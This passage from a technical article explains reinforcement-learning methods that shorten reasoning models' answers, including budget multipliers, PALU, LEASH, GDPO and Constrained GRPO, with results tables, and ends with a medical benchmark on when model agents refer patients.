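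The model also wrote more than 2,000 tokens on average. The budget applied to the training questions, with their cap of 4,000, while the tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens. AIME answers averaged 3,976 tokens and MATH answers 1,556. A developer who needs a particular average in use therefore has to train on questions like those that users will ask, or set the budget lower. Lowering it reduced both length and accuracy:

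| Budget | Accuracy | Tokens in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.28 | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.11 | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.33 | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.05 | 1,643 |

Nothing else needed retuning between these budgets, and results changed little when Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied the multiplier's step size tenfold. However, they capped the multiplier at 0.3 or less in those tests, so it had little room to overshoot. Training was 19% faster than with plain GRPO and used 22% less memory, because the model generated fewer tokens.

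### Making accuracy the constraint

A developer may know what accuracy they need better than how many tokens an answer should use. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) present PALU, a method that minimises length subject to a required accuracy, much as Bohez and colleagues minimised motor power subject to a required speed. PALU gives each question its own token limit and cuts off any answer that reaches it.

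PALU uses two rules instead of a gradually changing multiplier. If the model got a question right at least 80% of the time in the previous round, its token limit goes down by an amount that depends on how widely the lengths of the correct answers vary. Otherwise, the limit returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens.

For example, suppose the limit is 6,000 tokens and seven of eight answers to a question are correct. The longest correct answer has 5,800 tokens and the median has 3,800. In the main experiment, the limit falls by the difference, 2,000 tokens, to 4,000. Answers that would have run longer now fail, and GRPO trains the model to produce answers that finish within the limit. If accuracy on the question then falls below 80%, the limit returns to 16,000.

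Questions that the model often gets wrong therefore keep the full limit, and the model is pushed to be brief on questions it can already answer reliably. The method depends on correct answers varying in length, because if they were all equally long, cutting the limit by even one token could make every answer fail. Gao and colleagues found that the longest correct answers were typically two to three times as long as the shortest.

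On five test sets, PALU reduced the average length of R1-1.5B's answers from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, while accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. The training included 20 passes over 12,000 mathematics problems, and the comparison has no plain GRPO run with the same training, so some or all of the accuracy gain may come from practice at mathematics rather than brevity. Accuracy on Minerva fell from 26.0% to 24.2%, so a requirement on the training questions doesn't protect accuracy on every test.

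Gao and colleagues also trained on mathematics, logic and science questions together. Two competing methods used a fixed target of 8,000 tokens. They had little effect on the length of the small model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened these answers too because it doesn't need a target length.

### Changing the penalty during training

In LEASH, Li and colleagues directly tested whether adjusting the multiplier helps. They trained each model once with a constant multiplier and once with a multiplier that started at the same value and then adapted.

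Their reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus λ times the fraction by which the answer exceeds the target length, with a minimum of −1. A wrong answer therefore earns −1 at any length, and the penalty affects only correct answers. An extremely long correct answer can score as low as a wrong one but never lower, so this minimum serves the same purpose as LACONIC's ceiling.

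| Model and target | Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, untrained | – | 33.1 | 15,727 |
| R1-1.5B, 4,000 | constant | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| R1-1.5B, 4,000 | adaptive | 33.9 | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | – | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 | constant | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 | adaptive | 74.6 | 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | constant | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | adaptive | 70.1 | 12,042 |

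"Untrained" means without the extra training for length. The adaptive multiplier did clearly better than the constant one on the small model. On the larger model with an 8,000-token target, the choice made almost no difference, and both versions lost more than 5 points. Li and colleagues list only one constant value for each setting, 0.1 or 0.2, so trying other values might have found a better one. On general-knowledge tests, the constant version of the larger model was slightly more accurate at the 12,000-token target (71.2% against 70.4%).

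### Short examples and preferred short answers

Developers can also teach brevity with examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the language-model form of behavioural cloning, the model learns to reproduce short worked answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which the shorter is preferred, without a separate preference model. Gao and colleagues report results for several such methods on R1-1.5B, including two from Moonshot AI's work on its Kimi k1.5 model.

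| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.6 | 10,280 |
| Fine-tuning on short answers (Kimi k1.5) | 42.7 | 9,865 |
| Preference for short answers (Kimi k1.5) | 49.9 | 8,441 |
| Fine-tuning on compressed reasoning (TokenSkip) | 30.9 | 1,697 |
| Length penalty in the reward (Kimi k1.5) | 35.0 | 4,050 |
| PALU | 56.2 | 3,537 |

Fine-tuning on short answers reduced the average length by only 4% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. It cut Minerva answers from 7,076 tokens to 2,804 but made answers on MATH and AIME longer, so it didn't shorten answers consistently. TokenSkip did, but the model then solved far fewer problems. Training on preference pairs was the safest of these example-based methods. It shortened answers by 18% and slightly raised accuracy.

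These figures come from applying each recipe to one small model, so they don't show how well the methods worked on Kimi k1.5 itself. A model that can already produce concise solutions to nearly every problem, even if only some of the time, would have better short answers to learn from.

### Length rewards in larger models

Some companies have described the length rewards they use for their own models, including two models from 2025. According to Gao and colleagues, the reward for Kimi k1.5 falls as the answer gets longer, and the reward for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 depends on how far the answer's length is from a target.

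The controlled comparisons use much smaller models. PALU's largest has 14 billion parameters, and the models in the LACONIC and LEASH tests have between 1.5 and 4 billion. The LEASH results suggest caution in applying these findings to larger models. R1-1.5B became slightly more accurate while using 63% fewer tokens, whereas Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 5.5 points with a reduction of only 38%. The weaker model's long answers may have contained more unnecessary text. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the cause of the difference, but a developer couldn't assume that a 60% cut would be harmless for a stronger model.

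### Adding rewards before or after normalisation

LACONIC and LEASH combine accuracy and length into one reward and then calculate the advantages. The order matters because GRPO divides by a standard deviation. Suppose a developer rewards correctness and brevity with equal weights, and four answers to a prompt receive these scores:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
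|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | −0.78 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | −1.18 | −2 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness scores and 0.1 for brevity scores. If the developer adds the two scores and normalises the total, correctness has five times as much influence as brevity, although the weights are equal. If the developer normalises each score separately and then adds them, correctness and brevity have equal influence, because each now has a standard deviation of 1.

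The order of adding and normalising also determines how changing one weight affects the other goals. Suppose the brevity weight rises from 1 to 5. If the developer adds first, the total varies more, so the division shrinks everything and the influence of correctness falls from 0.98 to 0.71, even though its weight is still 1. If the developer normalises first, the influence of correctness stays at 1.

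In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) recommend normalising each reward before adding them together, arguing in part that adding first discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers and one earns nothing. Adding first gives the same advantages whether the other answer earns one of the two possible rewards or both. Normalising first gives that answer a larger advantage when it earns both.

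Separate normalisation can't resolve every conflict. If each answer earns exactly one of two equally weighted all-or-nothing rewards, the normalised scores still cancel. The method also enlarges small differences, so in the table the correct answer B ties with the wrong answer C, which is only slightly shorter. The weights now have a stable meaning, but the developer still has to choose them, and would probably want correctness to count for more here.

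Another option is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, which Liu, Dong and colleagues say DeepSeek does for its large model DeepSeek-V3.2. When they tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was learning to call external tools, the model followed the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76% for standard GRPO and 81% for GDPO. They tested only one small model and one pair of rewards here, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek made a mistake.

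### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

GDPO also gave better results than standard GRPO in mathematics. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained R1-1.5B with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model solved 29.8% of AIME problems and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. Standard GRPO reduced these figures to 23.1% and 10.8%, and GDPO reduced them to 29.4% and 6.5%.

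Under both algorithms, the model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Staying under a limit is much easier than solving a competition problem. Lowering the weight on length didn't reliably fix this. On a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

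A better solution was to give the length reward only to correct answers, so that short wrong answers received no reward. The table shows the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 55.4% of the problems before this training.

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
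| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

This change makes the length reward depend on success, which a fixed weight on two separate rewards can't do. After the change, lowering the weight also had the expected effect of steadily increasing the share of overlong answers.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination to shape how a model searches for information. The model earns a reward for the accuracy of its answer, 0.1 for sending more than two queries per search step on average, and 0.1 if its notes on the results contain the right answer. It gets the two smaller rewards only if its answer is at least partly correct. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so setting these two rewards to 0.1 instead of 1 doesn't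 reduce their influence. Only a separate weight can do that.

### Budgets with separate normalisation

Normalisation causes a further problem when an algorithm sets the weights itself. If every answer in a LACONIC group is correct, the rewards are 1 − λc and differ only in the cost term λc, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. As long as some answers exceed the budget by different amounts, a multiplier of 0.01 then pushes the model towards shorter answers as hard as a multiplier of 1. The algorithm can remove this pressure only by lowering λ to zero. This may also help to explain why LACONIC's step size made so little difference.

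Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, address this by normalising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They specify behaviour with indicator costs and target frequencies, as Roy and colleagues did for video-game characters, and use the same rescaling to make the weights add up to 1. They acknowledge that separate normalisation changes the original Lagrangian objective, but argue that each multiplier then controls its own constraint more reliably.

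The first test used a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of its time on lava and at most 1% with a nearly empty battery. When the algorithm added the signals before normalising them, the agent almost never broke either rule, even though the multipliers were small. This is expected from the cancellation, because even a tiny weight on lava has its full effect when every attempt in a group has the same reward. With separate normalisation, the agent used more of its allowance, and learning was steadier over five runs.

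The next test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from recorded driving scenes. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car, in 99% of scenes, to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road and drive in the right direction. A scene's overall score is zero if the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light.

| Training | No collision caused | On the road | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
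|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Overall score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constraints, adding first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, normalising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Constrained training with separate normalisation had the highest overall score, mainly because the car left the road less often, although the car made less progress than under the other methods. The method missed all three targets, narrowly for direction and by much more for collisions and staying on the road. In a harder set of synthetic scenes, the car stayed on the road only 83% of the time, and a constrained version of PPO scored slightly higher (0.536 against 0.516). Adding a budget to the training objective therefore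 didn't ensure that the finished model stayed within it.

Adding first failed here in the opposite way from how it failed on the grid. The multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car kept gaining progress and still missed the target. The same cancellation could explain this, because even a tiny weight on progress has its full effect in scenes where every sampled path stays on the road.

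In the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and used correctness and two rules about the form of the answer as constraints. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions.

| Model size | Method | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 62.9% | 297 |
| 1.5 billion | Constraints, adding first | 64.0% | 247 |
| 1.5 billion | Constraints, normalising first | 71.2% | 293 |
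| 3 billion | GDPO | 77.0% | 330 |
| 3 billion | Constraints, adding first | 75.1% | 335 |
| 3 billion | Constraints, normalising first | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| 7 billion | Constraints, adding first | 73.1% | 120 |
| 7 billion | Constraints, normalising first | 88.7% | 257 |

The largest difference was on the 7-billion-parameter model, where GDPO and the version that adds before normalising both used fewer tokens but got more questions wrong. Separate normalisation prevented most of this loss of accuracy, but the answers were about twice as long. A constrained version of PPO was slightly more accurate on that model, at 89.1%, but it used 328 tokens and needed a separate critic.

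### Knowing when to refer a patient

For a model that acts on someone's behalf, conduct includes staying within its authority. The medical benchmark *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests one form of this by checking whether a model refers patients it shouldn't treat itself. It simulates a general practice using 2,428 real patient records. The model can question and examine a patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. The simulator enforces the order of these steps by making some actions unavailable, so the model can't prescribe treatment before it has made a diagnosis. But the model has to learn to judge when to refer a patient.

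Skill at diagnosis didn't ensure good referrals. Among the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 failed to refer only 40.3% of them, but failed to treat 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed.

The team, which did not develop Constrained GRPO, then tested it by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with that method and with ordinary GRPO.

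| Training | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Missed local treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained GRPO did better than GRPO on all three measures, but its advantage on missed referrals is very small. The test included 201 patients who needed a specialist, so the two percentages correspond to 165 missed referrals for constrained GRPO and 168 for GRPO, a difference well within the range of chance. The constrained model still failed to refer about four in five of these patients. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and they state that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety.
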